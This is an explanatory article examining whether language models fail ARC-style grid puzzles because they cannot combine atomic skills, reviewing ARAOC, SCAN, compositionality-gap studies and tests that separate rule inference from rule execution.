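# Splitting a reasoning benchmark into atomic operations to test whether language models can combine skills

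## The question and the argument behind the test

When a language model (a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text) fails a hard reasoning test, researchers sometimes look for the reason by splitting the tasks into elementary operations. They check whether the model can carry out each operation alone, and then whether it can carry out two or more together. A clear example uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles about coloured grids.

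In one ARC-style puzzle, a blue block moves down one step and turns red. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) splits this rule into two atomic operations, moving the block and then changing its colour. An atomic operation is a transformation that the chosen decomposition does not split further, and a composed task is a puzzle that needs two or more atomic operations together. If a model can move blocks and can recolour them but fails this puzzle, the failure suggests that it cannot combine the two skills, although that conclusion does not clearly follow.

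### How ARC works

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) proposed ARC as a test of how people and machines handle problems they have not met before. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, 3.3 on average, and one hidden rule turns every input grid into its output grid. The test-taker then gets one new input grid, or occasionally more, and has to build the output from scratch, including its height and width. Grids run from 1×1 to 30×30 cells and use ten colours. The puzzles need no language or facts about the world, only notions that Chollet regards as close to innate in people, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

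The *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the yearly ARC competition, gives about the simplest possible example. Each input is a two-by-two grid with one coloured cell, and each output is the same grid with all four cells in that colour. Three example pairs, each in a different colour, show the rule, and the test grid has a fourth colour. Even here, the solver must work out from the examples which operation applies (rule inference) and then apply it correctly to a new input (rule execution).

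Scoring is by exact match, so an answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet gives a median grid height of nine and a median width of ten. A model that got each cell right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 90-cell grid of that size only about 40% of the time. The official score gives no partial credit, though some teams also track the share of correct cells, which ARC Prize describes as a second indicator of progress.

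Language models usually receive the grids as arrays of digits, one digit per colour. With 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red, a small version of the opening puzzle has the input rows 000, 010, 000 and the output rows 000, 000, 020. "One step down" is easy to see in a picture, but in text that runs row by row it means a shift by the full width of the grid, which varies from puzzle to puzzle. Pictures did not help the models of the time. When Wu and colleagues gave 100 ARC tasks to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had it answer in text, it solved 19 from text alone, 16 from pictures and text together, and one from pictures alone.

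People do much better. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks and together solved every one, although Wu and colleagues cite an average of about 75% for people in general. Among language models, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). The 19 out of 100 is higher, probably because those tasks came from ARC's public training set, which is easier. OpenAI's o3 then reached 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation.

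Those low scores have since risen sharply. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists 97.5% for that Anthropic model on the original ARC and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 91.25% for the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks. Some of the strong systems also divide the work differently. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, in which the model writes programs for the transformation and tests them. The model must still find the right combination of operations, but a computer can then execute it. The failures that Wu and colleagues analyzed come from older models that wrote out the grid themselves, and they matter now as evidence of how skills combine.

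### Prompting and training

In-context examples are worked examples that the user puts in the prompt. The model can use them, but its parameters don't change. ARC's demonstration pairs are given to a language model this way. Chain of thought is text in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. On the opening puzzle, it might first write down the grid with the block moved, then recolour it.

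Supervised fine-tuning further trains a model on inputs paired with correct outputs, adjusting its parameters to make those outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model makes its own attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This method doesn't need example solutions for the model to copy. Either method can use single-operation tasks, composed tasks or a mixture.

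### The argument in four premises

The reasoning from "it can do the parts" to "it cannot combine them" has four premises:

1. The hard task consists of these atomic operations.
2. The model can do each of them.
3. It fails the whole more often than its errors on the parts explain.
4. So what it lacks is the ability to combine.

Each can fail separately, and the opening puzzle is enough to show how.

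The change to the block can be described as "move, then recolour" or as "erase the blue block and paint a red one a row lower". Both produce the same grid, but a model that solved the puzzle the second way would never have moved anything. Wu and colleagues compiled their list of six operations by reading through ARC's tasks by hand, and other readers might have chosen different ones. Chollet's original paper makes a similar suggestion, that a solver could search through combinations of basic functions. He also warned that a set of functions able to express every ARC task might be hard to write down, since ARC's range of tasks has no formal definition.

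The second premise depends on what "can do" means and how reliable the skill must be. A model might move a block perfectly when a user tells it to, but fail to work out from three examples that the puzzle requires moving it. ARC requires both inferring the operation and executing it. Reliability matters because a model that moves blocks correctly nine times in ten and recolours them correctly nine times in ten should fail nearly one in five puzzles that combine the two, if its errors are independent. Failure on combined puzzles is no evidence for the third premise until the evaluator has accounted for these expected errors.

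Premise four is an inference from the other premises, and it can be false even when they are true. In a puzzle that only moves a block, the block keeps its colour, so colour can be used to match objects in the output to objects in the input. If the puzzle also changes the block's colour, that clue disappears. A model might then fail because it doesn't match the red block in the output to the blue block in the input, a difficulty that neither single-operation test contains. A defender of the argument could answer that combining skills means handling such interactions. That may be right, but "the ability to combine" would then cover several different abilities, and training that improves one need not improve the others.

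The following sections test the premises in order because each step depends on the one before. Measuring a model's skill at the parts requires an agreed list of them, and that measurement is then needed for comparison with its performance on the whole.

### Earlier tests

From the 1980s on, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and others argued that neural networks could not explain how people recombine what they know. Someone who learns a new verb "to dax", for example, immediately understands "dax twice". In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned this thought experiment into a test called SCAN and presented it at a conference in 2018. A network reads a command such as "jump around right" and must output the matching sequence of actions. The 20,910 possible commands use only 13 words.

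When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random into training and test sets, the best recurrent network (an older design that reads a sequence word by word) got 99.8% of the test commands right. They then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, alongside full sets of composed commands for other verbs such as "walk" and "run". The best network got 1.2% of the composed "jump" commands right. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the training outputs, where the left-turn action also appeared inside longer sequences, for commands like "walk left", while the jump action appeared only alone. When training included 8 different composed "jump" commands, a network got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%.

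SCAN showed that a network can master a part in isolation and still fail to use it in combinations whose pattern it has seen with other parts. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up that tested networks on new phrases made of familiar words. Generalisation was considerably better, but the researchers still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

Press and colleagues brought the question to large language models in 2022 by testing the GPT-3 family on questions that need two facts in a row. One such question asks for the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, which requires the name John Boyne and then the year 1971. They found that models could often give both facts separately but still got the combined answer wrong, and called this the "compositionality gap". *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick,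 2025) measures the gap by taking the examples where a model gets both steps right separately and calculating the share where it gets the combination wrong. This excludes every example where the model gets either step wrong, so it tests the third premise fairly directly.

Saha notes in *Compositional Reasoning In LLMs Is Far From Being Solved* that larger GPT-3 models did not have a smaller gap, although prompts that made the model ask itself follow-up questions helped. Size matters somewhat in newer models. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap of 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% in the largest, with no improvement from 70 to 405 billion parameters. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model from the same company that reasons at length before it answers.

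In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied longer chains of steps in multi-digit multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They represented each problem as a graph of intermediate results to see where solutions went wrong. As the problems grew, accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications made it almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on, but accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones.

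Their main evidence about combining skills comes from two kinds of error. A local error is a wrong calculation from correct inputs, and a propagation error is a correct calculation from inputs that were already wrong. Propagation errors were usually more common, and the share of correct steps fell deeper in the graph. They took both findings to suggest that the models could do single steps but could not plan and compose them. That inference seems too quick, because one early slip in a long multiplication spoils every later result that depends on it. Propagation errors would therefore accumulate even in a model whose only fault was an occasional slip. Dziri and colleagues make a related point in their theoretical section. If each step has a fixed chance of going wrong and lucky recoveries are rare, the chance of a correct final answer shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

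The paper offers better evidence elsewhere. The partial computations in test problems the models solved had appeared in the training data much more often than those in problems they failed. This suggests that the models were matching familiar fragments and had not learned the general procedure, though a correlation cannot prove it.

### Why the answer matters

The answer affects what to train a model on. If a model fails composed tasks because it is weak at one part, practice on that part should help. If it can do the parts but cannot combine them, more practice on the parts won't help, and the training data need to include composed tasks. Those are harder to supply. Saha points out that nobody can collect data for every possible use, and the number of combinations grows fast. Six operations give 36 ordered pairs and 216 ordered triples, counting repeats. Training on composed tasks is therefore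 practical only if practice on some combinations carries over to others. The SCAN result with 32 composed commands is an early sign that it can, at least for a small artificial language.

The answer also affects how far anyone can trust tests of single skills. If accuracy on the parts predicted accuracy on the whole, an evaluator could test a model's skills one by one and calculate how well it would use them together. That would have failed for the SCAN networks, because a test of "jump" alone would have greatly overestimated how well they could use the word in composed commands. Nor could an evaluator have predicted from their scores on composed "jump" commands how much a few dozen more training examples would improve them.

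## What counts as an atomic operation

The argument's first premise is that ARC's tasks are made up of operations from a given list. Wu and colleagues made the list by reading all 800 tasks in ARC's public training and evaluation sets and choosing six operations that they believe can produce the rules of most of them. For each operation, they generated 100 new puzzles, each with three example pairs and one test pair. These 600 puzzles make up ARAOC (Abstraction and Reasoning on Atom Operation Corpus).

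### The six operations

| Operation | How the output comes from the input | Rows and columns of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Move | A block of cells shifts 1 to 8 steps in one of eight directions (diagonals included) and stays inside the grid | 1 to 16 |
| Change Color | A block takes another colour, but not black | 1 to 16 |
| Copy | A duplicate of a block appears 1 to 8 steps away, inside the grid and clear of the original | 1 to 16 |
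| Mirror | A reflection of the whole grid joins the original above, below, to the left or to the right | 1 to 16 |
| Fill Internal | The black inside of a closed shape takes a colour | 3 to 16 |
| Scale | The whole grid repeats in a pattern set by its own coloured cells | 2 to 5 |

The rule of the opening puzzle combines Move and Change Color. In the slightly larger case below, with the same digits for the colours, a blue two-by-two block moves one step down and to the right and then turns red:

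```
input     after Move     after Change Color
1100      0000           0000
1100      0110           0220
0000      0110           0220
0000      0000           0000
```

A solver sees only the left and right grids and has to infer an intermediate grid like the middle one. Recolouring the block first and then moving it gives the same output, so the solver cannot tell the order from the examples.

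The scale operation replaces each coloured cell with a copy of the whole grid, and each black cell with a black area of the same size. For example, with 3 for green and 0 for black, a grid with rows 33 and 30 becomes one with rows 3333, 3030, 3300 and 3000. A five-by-five input gives an output of 625 cells, all of which must be right.

### Tasks as graphs of skills

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general notation for decompositions of this kind. It represents a task as a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each node is one use of a skill and has an arrow to every node that uses its output. The last node gives the answer.

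The running example is building a binary search tree from the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Smaller numbers go to the left of a given number and larger ones go to the right. The only skill is insertion. Inserting 1 into an empty tree puts it at the top. Then 2 goes below 1 on the right because it is larger, and 3 goes below 2 on the right because it is larger than both. The graph is a chain of three nodes, all labelled "insert", and each insertion after the first starts from the tree that the previous one produced.

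Each node outputs f(x), where f is the skill and x is its input. Another function, ψ, builds that input as x = ψ(ℓ, z), where z stands for the outputs of earlier nodes and ℓ for what the task supplies at that step. For the last insertion, z is the tree that holds 1 and 2, ℓ is the number 3, and ψ combines them into the form the insertion skill needs.

He et al. distinguish three levels of difficulty. At the lowest, a single skill repeats along a chain, as in the tree example, and the solver has to stay correct over many steps. At the middle level, chains mix several skills, such as insertions and deletions, and the solver must also turn the output of one skill into a suitable input for another. At the highest, the graph branches and merges. Their example is a segment tree, which stores a summary of each stretch of a list, such as its sum, and computes it from the summaries of the two halves.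 The solver can work out the halves in either order but has to keep the first result until the second is ready.

In this notation, the opening puzzle is a chain from Move to Change Color. Someone could equally draw it as two branches, one for the block's new position and one for its new colour, that merge when the solver paints the result. Both drawings fit the puzzle, so its level depends on the choice of drawing.

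ARC also gives the solver less information than the tree example does. A tree-building prompt includes the operations and the numbers, but in an ARC puzzle the solver must infer the graph, and the direction, distance and colour that would take the place of ℓ, from the examples. The function ψ can also involve work that the atomic operations don't cover. Suppose the rule for the row 100 is to move the block one step right and then mirror the grid to the right, which gives 010010. Mirroring first gives 100001, which has two blocks, so "move the block" is ambiguous. A solver that mirrors first needs some way to pick a block, and neither Move nor Mirror provides one.

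The notation can record a decomposition but provides no way to choose one. He et al. assume a set of skills. Inserting 3 into their tree takes two comparisons, so if "compare" and "go right" were the atomic skills, the same task would be a longer chain. Any list therefore needs some defence, and three requirements seem reasonable: the operations should cover the tasks, no operation should contain another, and applying them should require no skill outside the list.

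### Do six operations cover ARC?

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that "very few tasks" may fall outside their six operations. Whether this is true depends on what counts as covering a task. A solver could reach almost any output the same size as the input by moving and recolouring cells one at a time, but it would need a different sequence for each grid. The claim is only interesting if a single composition of operations turns every input of a task into its output.

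Gaps in the list of six operations are easy to find. In one training task, the output consists of four copies of the input, each rotated 90 degrees further than the last. No combination of horizontal and vertical reflections produces a quarter turn, so the six operations have no general way to express this rule. *PotARCin* (2026) sorts 50 new ARC-style tasks by their main operation, and its seven groups include path-finding, logical constraints, and simulated physics such as gravity and bouncing. Two tasks fit no group. These tasks are not from ARC itself, but the grouping suggests that other people might have chosen a very different list of operations.

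Better evidence on coverage comes from programmers who try to solve ARC by searching for a program. They write a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose built-in functions serve as the atomic operations. Michael Hodel's language for ARC has 160 such functions, by the count in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), and comes with hand-written programs for all 400 training tasks. According to *CodeIt* (2024), Hodel designed it without looking at the evaluation tasks, but LeGris and colleagues had a language model write working programs in it for 361 of the 392 evaluation tasks they needed. So a fixed list of operations can cover nearly all of ARC, but this list is much longer than ARAOC's six. It includes functions that ARAOC has no operation for, such as finding the most common item, counting colours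 or choosing between two actions depending on a condition.

The numbers 6 and 160 are not directly comparable, because Move alone allows eight directions and eight distances, or 64 variants, while Hodel's language has a separate function for each rotation. The length of a list also depends on its purpose. Batorski, Brinkmann and Swoboda (2025), in *NSA*, took a language with 4 filters and 12 transformations and added 15 more transformations. They warn that a longer list enlarges the search, so a program may miss solutions it used to find. This is a practical reason to keep a list short, regardless of which operations are elementary.

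The choice of language also changes how many steps a task has. Batorski and colleagues found that three transformations were enough for most tasks their language can express. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) reports a median of 18 function calls in programs for the training tasks, though these programs also have to handle grids more varied than the original ones. Because errors accumulate over steps, an evaluator predicting composed accuracy has to count steps in the same operations whose accuracy they measured.

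A program that reproduces every example may still not be the task's rule. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, wrote a language of 91 functions after studying ARC-AGI-2's 1,000 training tasks. They then used a language model to write programs in this language for 120 evaluation tasks, and an automatic search to improve them. They found programs that reproduced all the examples for 106 tasks, but solved at most 68. For at least 38 tasks, then, the program fit the examples but gave the wrong test output. Someone who splits a puzzle into operations by hand also risks finding a set that fits the examples but isn't the rule.

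### Operations that contain other operations

ARAOC's list fails the second requirement because Copy contains Move. Wu and colleagues describe Copy as duplicating a block and then moving the duplicate, so a model that fails at Move should tend to fail at Copy. Their simplest composed tasks combine these two operations, and some of the combinations add nothing new. For example, if a block's duplicate appears two steps to the right and then moves one step further, the result is the same as a single Copy with a distance of three. If the original block moves instead, the puzzle needs both operations.

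Mirror is also a compound. In Hodel's language, one function flips the grid and another joins the flipped grid to the original. Scale is the least elementary of the six. It makes many copies of the grid, arranges them in a larger one, and checks the colour of the cell matching each copy to decide whether to blank that copy. Scale can therefore be split further into copying, placing and erasing.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, handle such overlaps more strictly. They call a program reducible if another program with fewer levels of nesting computes the same function. For example, flipping a grid left to right and then top to bottom is the same as rotating it by a half turn, and recolouring an object twice is the same as applying only the last recolouring. Using 119 of Hodel's functions, they list and exclude 85 pairs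 that can be reduced in ways like these. They also run each candidate program on 29 varied grids and compare its outputs with those of less nested programs.

A program can pass that check and still look simpler than it is, because a solver sees only three examples. If every example grid is symmetric, flipping and then recolouring gives the same result as recolouring alone. Ma and Anand therefore choose the example grids to rule out as many one-function explanations as possible. Without both checks, a model could solve a task meant to require several operations with only one, and its success would not be evidence that it can combine skills. The same caution applies to the 36 ordered pairs that ARAOC's six operations allow, since applying Change Color twice to the same block is equivalent to a single Change Color.

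### Skills missing from the list

Even a complete list of actions doesn't specify which objects to apply them to. In the ARAOC examples that Wu and colleagues print, each grid contains a single block, so the solver doesn't have to choose one. Many ARC puzzles contain several objects. In one, every shape turns blue except the least common, which turns red. The Change Color operation covers the recoloring, but the solver must also compare the shapes to find the least common one. LeGris and colleagues found that people's most frequent wrong answer was to color the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

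This kind of error is common. LeGris and colleagues searched for programs that reproduce people's and models' wrong answers, and found them for about half. In the largest category, the program applies the right operation with the wrong attribute, parameter or input, such as a fixed colour where the rule requires working one out. This category accounts for 45% of the reproduced human errors and 64% of those from Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight reasoning model. Another language model assigned the categories, and in a trial on errors of known type, the whole procedure found the right category only about three times in four. Still, this category is much larger than the others, and a benchmark of six actions on single blocks would hardly detect such errors.

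Finding the objects is a skill, since adjacent cells of different colours may form one object in one puzzle and two in another. *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI* (2024) describes a language that began with 74 functions, all of which turned whole grids into grids. The second version had 89, including six ways to detect objects, because what counts as an object varies from task to task. The third had 98 and could also filter objects by properties such as size and symmetry. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC, includes comparison, containment and adjacency among the kinds of reasoning the tasks require.

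Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, treat selection as a separate part. Their generator builds each puzzle from a layout that sets the scene, a selector that picks objects or regions, and an action that changes them. Changing only the selector, for example from "inside the rectangle" to "above the reference object", makes a different puzzle even if the action is still to turn the objects green. On 1,600 generated puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B had the highest overall accuracy of the models tested, at 63%. It scored 73% on puzzles about above and below, but 36% on same and different and 33% on counting. The two low-scoring groups require comparing and counting, and ARAOC leaves both skills off its list.

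### Splitting tasks and building them

Mondorf and colleagues, like Ma and Anand, generate tasks by combining known parts rather than taking existing puzzles apart, so they know which program produced each answer. They can also count how often each part occurs, produce any number of new tasks, and check for shorter solutions. When a model fails a task, they can test it on exactly the parts that task used.

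Building tasks this way still takes a lot of checking. Ma and Anand found that about 10% of their early three-level training programs had shorter equivalents, and largely fixed this by comparing each program with 33,000 two-level programs instead of 5,000. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed all their puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or examples that allowed more than one reading. A clean result also applies only to the tasks that were built, so even if it shows that a model fails to combine certain operations, the same failure may not explain low scores on ARC.

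Splitting existing tasks, by contrast, has the advantage of dealing with the benchmark that people care about, but it can only show that some composition of operations reproduces the answers. Hodel points out that the true logic of an ARC task is "not well-defined", so there may be no answer to whether the task "consists of" that composition. ARAOC uses both methods. Its single-operation puzzles and its puzzles that combine Move with Copy are built from parts, but Wu and colleagues also use ARC itself to test complex combinations, which relies on their reading of the 800 tasks.

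The two methods can be combined. Mondorf and colleagues wrote programs in their system for every task in the original ConceptARC, a hand-made collection of ARC-style puzzles, and checked that the programs gave the right outputs, so the system's parts can express an existing benchmark as well as new puzzles. Wu and colleagues could have supported their first premise in the same way, by writing a working program built from the six operations for each ARC task they regard as covered.

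### Atomic for whom?

In all of these lists, which operations count as atomic depends on the language. Turning a grid and recolouring it takes two functions in Hodel's language, but a designer could add a single function that does both, and the composed task would become atomic. Ma and Anand's test cannot rule this out, because it only checks whether a shorter program exists in the language they chose.

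The choice of language can change the diagnosis of a single wrong answer. LeGris and colleagues describe a puzzle in which single cells must grow into three-by-three squares of a new colour. Suppose a solver draws the square but leaves the centre cell in its old colour. One program produces this grid by recolouring only the background cells around the centre, so it applies the right operation to too few cells. Another leaves out the step that fills the inside of the square, so an operation is missing. The grid doesn't show which of these the solver did, if either.

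Neural networks may also divide the work differently from any list of operations that people write. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes a network called CompressARC that can shift shapes by short distances but cannot do translation in general. ARAOC counts both as Move. CompressARC's designers attribute its abilities to particular layers they built into it, so its natural units are whatever those layers compute. Gao, Schölkopf and Geiger (2026), in *Slots, Transitions, Loops*, built a network that learns ARC rules without a list of named operations. It changes the grid in two ways, by carrying existing content to new positions and by writing new content. Move and Copy are the same kind of change under that division, and Change Color is a different kind. Neither system is a language model, so they show only that other divisions can work.

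Evidence from language models is more favourable to human lists. Mondorf and colleagues found that the models' internal representations of their puzzles grouped mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removal or movement. Puzzles that move objects often had similar representations even when their rules were otherwise quite different. So names like "move" and "recolour" seem to match distinctions in the models' representations. This doesn't show that a model solves a puzzle by carrying out a "move" step and then a "recolour" step, because two puzzles can have similar representations however the model produces the answer.

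## What it means for a model to have an atomic skill

The argument's second premise is that the model can do each operation. A puzzle with a single operation doesn't test this in isolation, because the model must also read the arrays well enough to see where the blocks are and infer the rule before executing it. Exact-match scoring doesn't show which of these three steps failed. Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of ARC-like benchmarks in general in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, and add that a model may also solve a task because it remembers a similar one.

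### Scores on single operations

Wu and colleagues tested six language models, all available by 2024, on ARAOC. The table shows the percentage of each operation's 100 puzzles that each of the two strongest models solved. The last column comes from a later experiment that replaced the arrays with lists of coordinates.

| Operation | Llama 3 70B, arrays | GPT-4o, arrays | GPT-4o, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
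| Move | 8 | 13 | 53 |
| Change Color | 92 | 98 | 99 |
| Copy | 4 | 15 | 40 |
| Mirror | 7 | 12 | 30 |
| Fill Internal | 64 | 96 | 72 |
| Scale | 3 | 2 | 4 |

GPT-4o had the best array score on every operation except Scale, where no model scored above 3%. Yet even GPT-4o lacked four of the six operations, so the second premise fails for it before any test of combination. This is a problem for Wu and colleagues' simplest combination test, which uses Move and Copy.

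With 100 puzzles per operation, the differences between 12%, 13% and 15% could easily be chance, but the gap between those scores and 96% is far too large to be. The two easy operations only replace some digits in the input array, while the four hard ones put content in new positions. Mirror and Scale also change the size of the grid, and GPT-4o gave a grid of the wrong size in 48% of Mirror puzzles and 72% of Scale puzzles.

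These scores are out of date. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on ConceptARC in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, giving them the grids as text and access to Python. On the puzzles about copying, o4-mini scored 90% and people scored 78%. On the puzzles about moving objects to a boundary, o3 scored 80%.

### Where GPT-4o's skill broke down

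Wu and colleagues varied the puzzles in several ways to find out what made the hard operations hard. For Move and Copy, they generated 50 input grids each and made six puzzles from every grid, so that only the distance and direction of the movement changed. GPT-4o's accuracy, in percent, was:

| | Up 1 | Up 2 | Up 3 | Up-right 1 | Up-right 2 | Up-right 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 24 | 26 | 17 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
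| Copy | 46 | 38 | 27 | 11 | 6 | 10 |

Longer moves were mostly harder, and diagonal moves were much harder, which distance can't explain. GPT-4o succeeded at moving one step up and to the right only 9% of the time, compared with 26% for moving two steps up, even though the diagonal move is at most two single steps.

The way arrays are written as text may explain part of the difference. Moving a block up one step turns the rows 0000, 0110, 0110 into 0110, 0110, 0000, which changes only the order of the rows. Moving the block up and to the right instead gives 0011, 0011, 0000, so the model has to rewrite each row that contains part of the block. A model could therefore get straight upward moves right by reordering lines, without any general ability to shift a block. If so, moves to the left or right should be as hard as diagonal ones, but Wu and colleagues did not include them in this comparison.

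They also halved the range of grid sizes, so the average grid shrank from about ten by ten cells to about five by five. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 13% to 28% on Move and from 15% to 34% on Copy. Smaller grids give fewer chances for error, but if GPT-4o's only fault were a small, constant chance of getting each cell wrong, 13% on the larger Move grids would imply roughly 60% on grids with a quarter as many cells. It must also have been misreading the grids or inferring the wrong rule. The comparison is imperfect because a block can't move as far in a small grid.

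The largest improvement came from replacing the array in the prompt with the grid's dimensions and a list of the coordinates of its coloured cells. A move then means adding the same two numbers to every pair of coordinates. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 53% on Move, 40% on Copy and 30% on Mirror. The rules were the same, so in many of the puzzles it had failed, the difficulty was working out the cells' positions from the array. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that the models have trouble forming a global picture of the grid from an array.

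Coordinates did not help on every task. Accuracy on Fill Internal fell from 96% to 72%, perhaps because the coordinate list leaves out black cells, including those inside the shape that the model has to fill. An array shows those cells as zeros. On Mirror, GPT-4o no longer got the grid size wrong, but it still failed 70% of the puzzles, so the size errors had been hiding other errors.

Wu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could read arrays by asking it directly about the test inputs of the Move puzzles. It gave the array's size correctly every time, located the corners of the block in 91% of cases, and wrote out the transpose, with rows and columns swapped, correctly in 91%. A transpose rearranges the whole grid, and one wrong digit spoils it. GPT-4o could do this when the prompt named the operation, but it rarely moved one block correctly when it had to infer the move from examples. This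 suggests that rule inference is a large part of the problem, although the transpose is also a standard operation that will have appeared often in its training data. Weaker models did have trouble reading arrays. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, located the block in only 4% of cases.

A model that can locate a block may not use that location to solve a puzzle. When the prompt told GPT-4o to ignore sizes and locations, its accuracy went from 13% to 11% on Move and from 15% to 14% on Copy. Changes of one or two puzzles in a hundred could easily be due to chance, so they are weak evidence for Wu and colleagues' conclusion that location matters. GPT-4o may have ignored the instruction, or it may have made little use of locations even without it.

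The last variation changed whether a model writes the original row or its reversal first. Mirroring the row 100 to the right gives 100001, and mirroring it to the left gives 001100. On small grids of three to seven rows and columns, GPT-4o solved 28% of the rightward puzzles and 13% of the leftward ones. GPT-3.5 solved 20% and 11%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to left-to-right generation. In the rightward case, the model copies the original row and can then reverse what it has just written, while in the leftward case it has to write the reversal first. This is plausible, but the model can refer to the original row in the prompt in both cases. The order of writing also can't explain why GPT-4o failed 72% of the easier, rightward puzzles.

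### Answers without written reasoning

Under the standard ARAOC prompt, models had to answer "without analysis". GPT-4o therefore had to start writing the output grid immediately, without first noting how far the block had moved in the first example or checking this against the second. The array questions had the same restriction, and GPT-4o did well on them, so it could carry out at least one named operation without written steps. But inferring an unnamed operation also involves comparing several grids and rejecting rules that don't fit. This test would therefore count a model as unable to move a block even if it could solve a Move puzzle with three lines of working.

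Wu and colleagues report no ARAOC scores with written reasoning, so it is hard to tell how much the restriction lowered GPT-4o's scores. They left out o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, because it was slow and they had limited access to it. It had also scored barely higher than GPT-4o on 50 ARC tasks, at 18% against 16%.

Results on ConceptARC suggest that letting the models reason would not have been enough. GPT-4o scored only 14.6% on the text version, even though Beger and colleagues required it to include its reasoning in its answer. At medium reasoning effort, o3 scored 77.1%. The two models differ in much more than how long they reason, but o3 scored 68.3% at low effort, so extra reasoning did help a model trained to use it. ARAOC's scores are best read as what 2024 models could do in a single pass. An evaluator who compares them with scores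 on composed tasks needs to apply the same restriction to those tasks, or the comparison will mix the effect of combining operations with the effect of written reasoning.

### Testing inference and execution separately

None of the ARAOC variations state the rule in words, so they give only indirect evidence about whether models fail to infer the rule or fail to execute it. A more direct method is to set the same problem twice, once with the rule stated and once with only examples. O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) did this with altered arithmetic in *MatheMagic*. They took calculations from school maths problems and changed the rules in nine ways, such as adding 5 to every result, so that 123 + 10 is 138, or reversing the digits of every number. Each of their five test sets had 405 problems.

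Qwen2.5 72B, an open-weight model from 2024, answered 81.7% of problems correctly when the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples. With 512 examples and no stated rule, it answered 51.3% correctly. The true gap is probably wider, because about a fifth of the answers are the same in ordinary arithmetic. When O'Brien and colleagues removed those problems, the score from examples fell to 44.1%, while the score with the stated rule stayed the same. Qwen2.5 could execute many rules that it failed to infer. GPT-5, a later model, was much better at inferring rules, scoring 73.7% from 8 examples and 87.7% from 512.

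Arithmetic avoids the problem of reading a grid, where models can fail even when told the rule. In *Stuck in the Matrix*, Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) placed an X on a grid of dots and told models to reflect it across the middle, horizontally or vertically, and give its new coordinates, so the models didn't have to infer a rule. On the five smallest grid sizes, GPT-4o was right 6% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62%, or 70% when it could reason first. On the five largest, which went up to 200 by 200, every model scored zero.

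Most of these errors came from misreading the grid. Claude often misidentified the X's location but consistently computed the correct reflection of the location it had identified. A test that marks only the final answer would have hidden its success at this step. Bai and colleagues used larger grids than ARAOC and a different layout, with dots separated by spaces, which may explain the gap between GPT-4o's 6% and its 91% for locating blocks in ARAOC's arrays. In a related task, the models did better when the researchers removed the spaces. A model's ability to read a grid evidently depends on details unrelated to the operation.

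People rarely have this trouble. In the 2021 study *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, one group wrote instructions for ARC tasks, and another used them to try to produce the output without seeing the examples. For 354 of 400 tasks, at least one set of instructions worked.

Another approach is to ask for both the rule and the grid and mark them separately. Beger and colleagues did this for o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 480 ConceptARC test grids. They sorted the rules by hand into those that matched the designers' intention, those that fit the examples in some unintended way, and those that did not fit. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. That rule fit every example but gave the wrong test grid.

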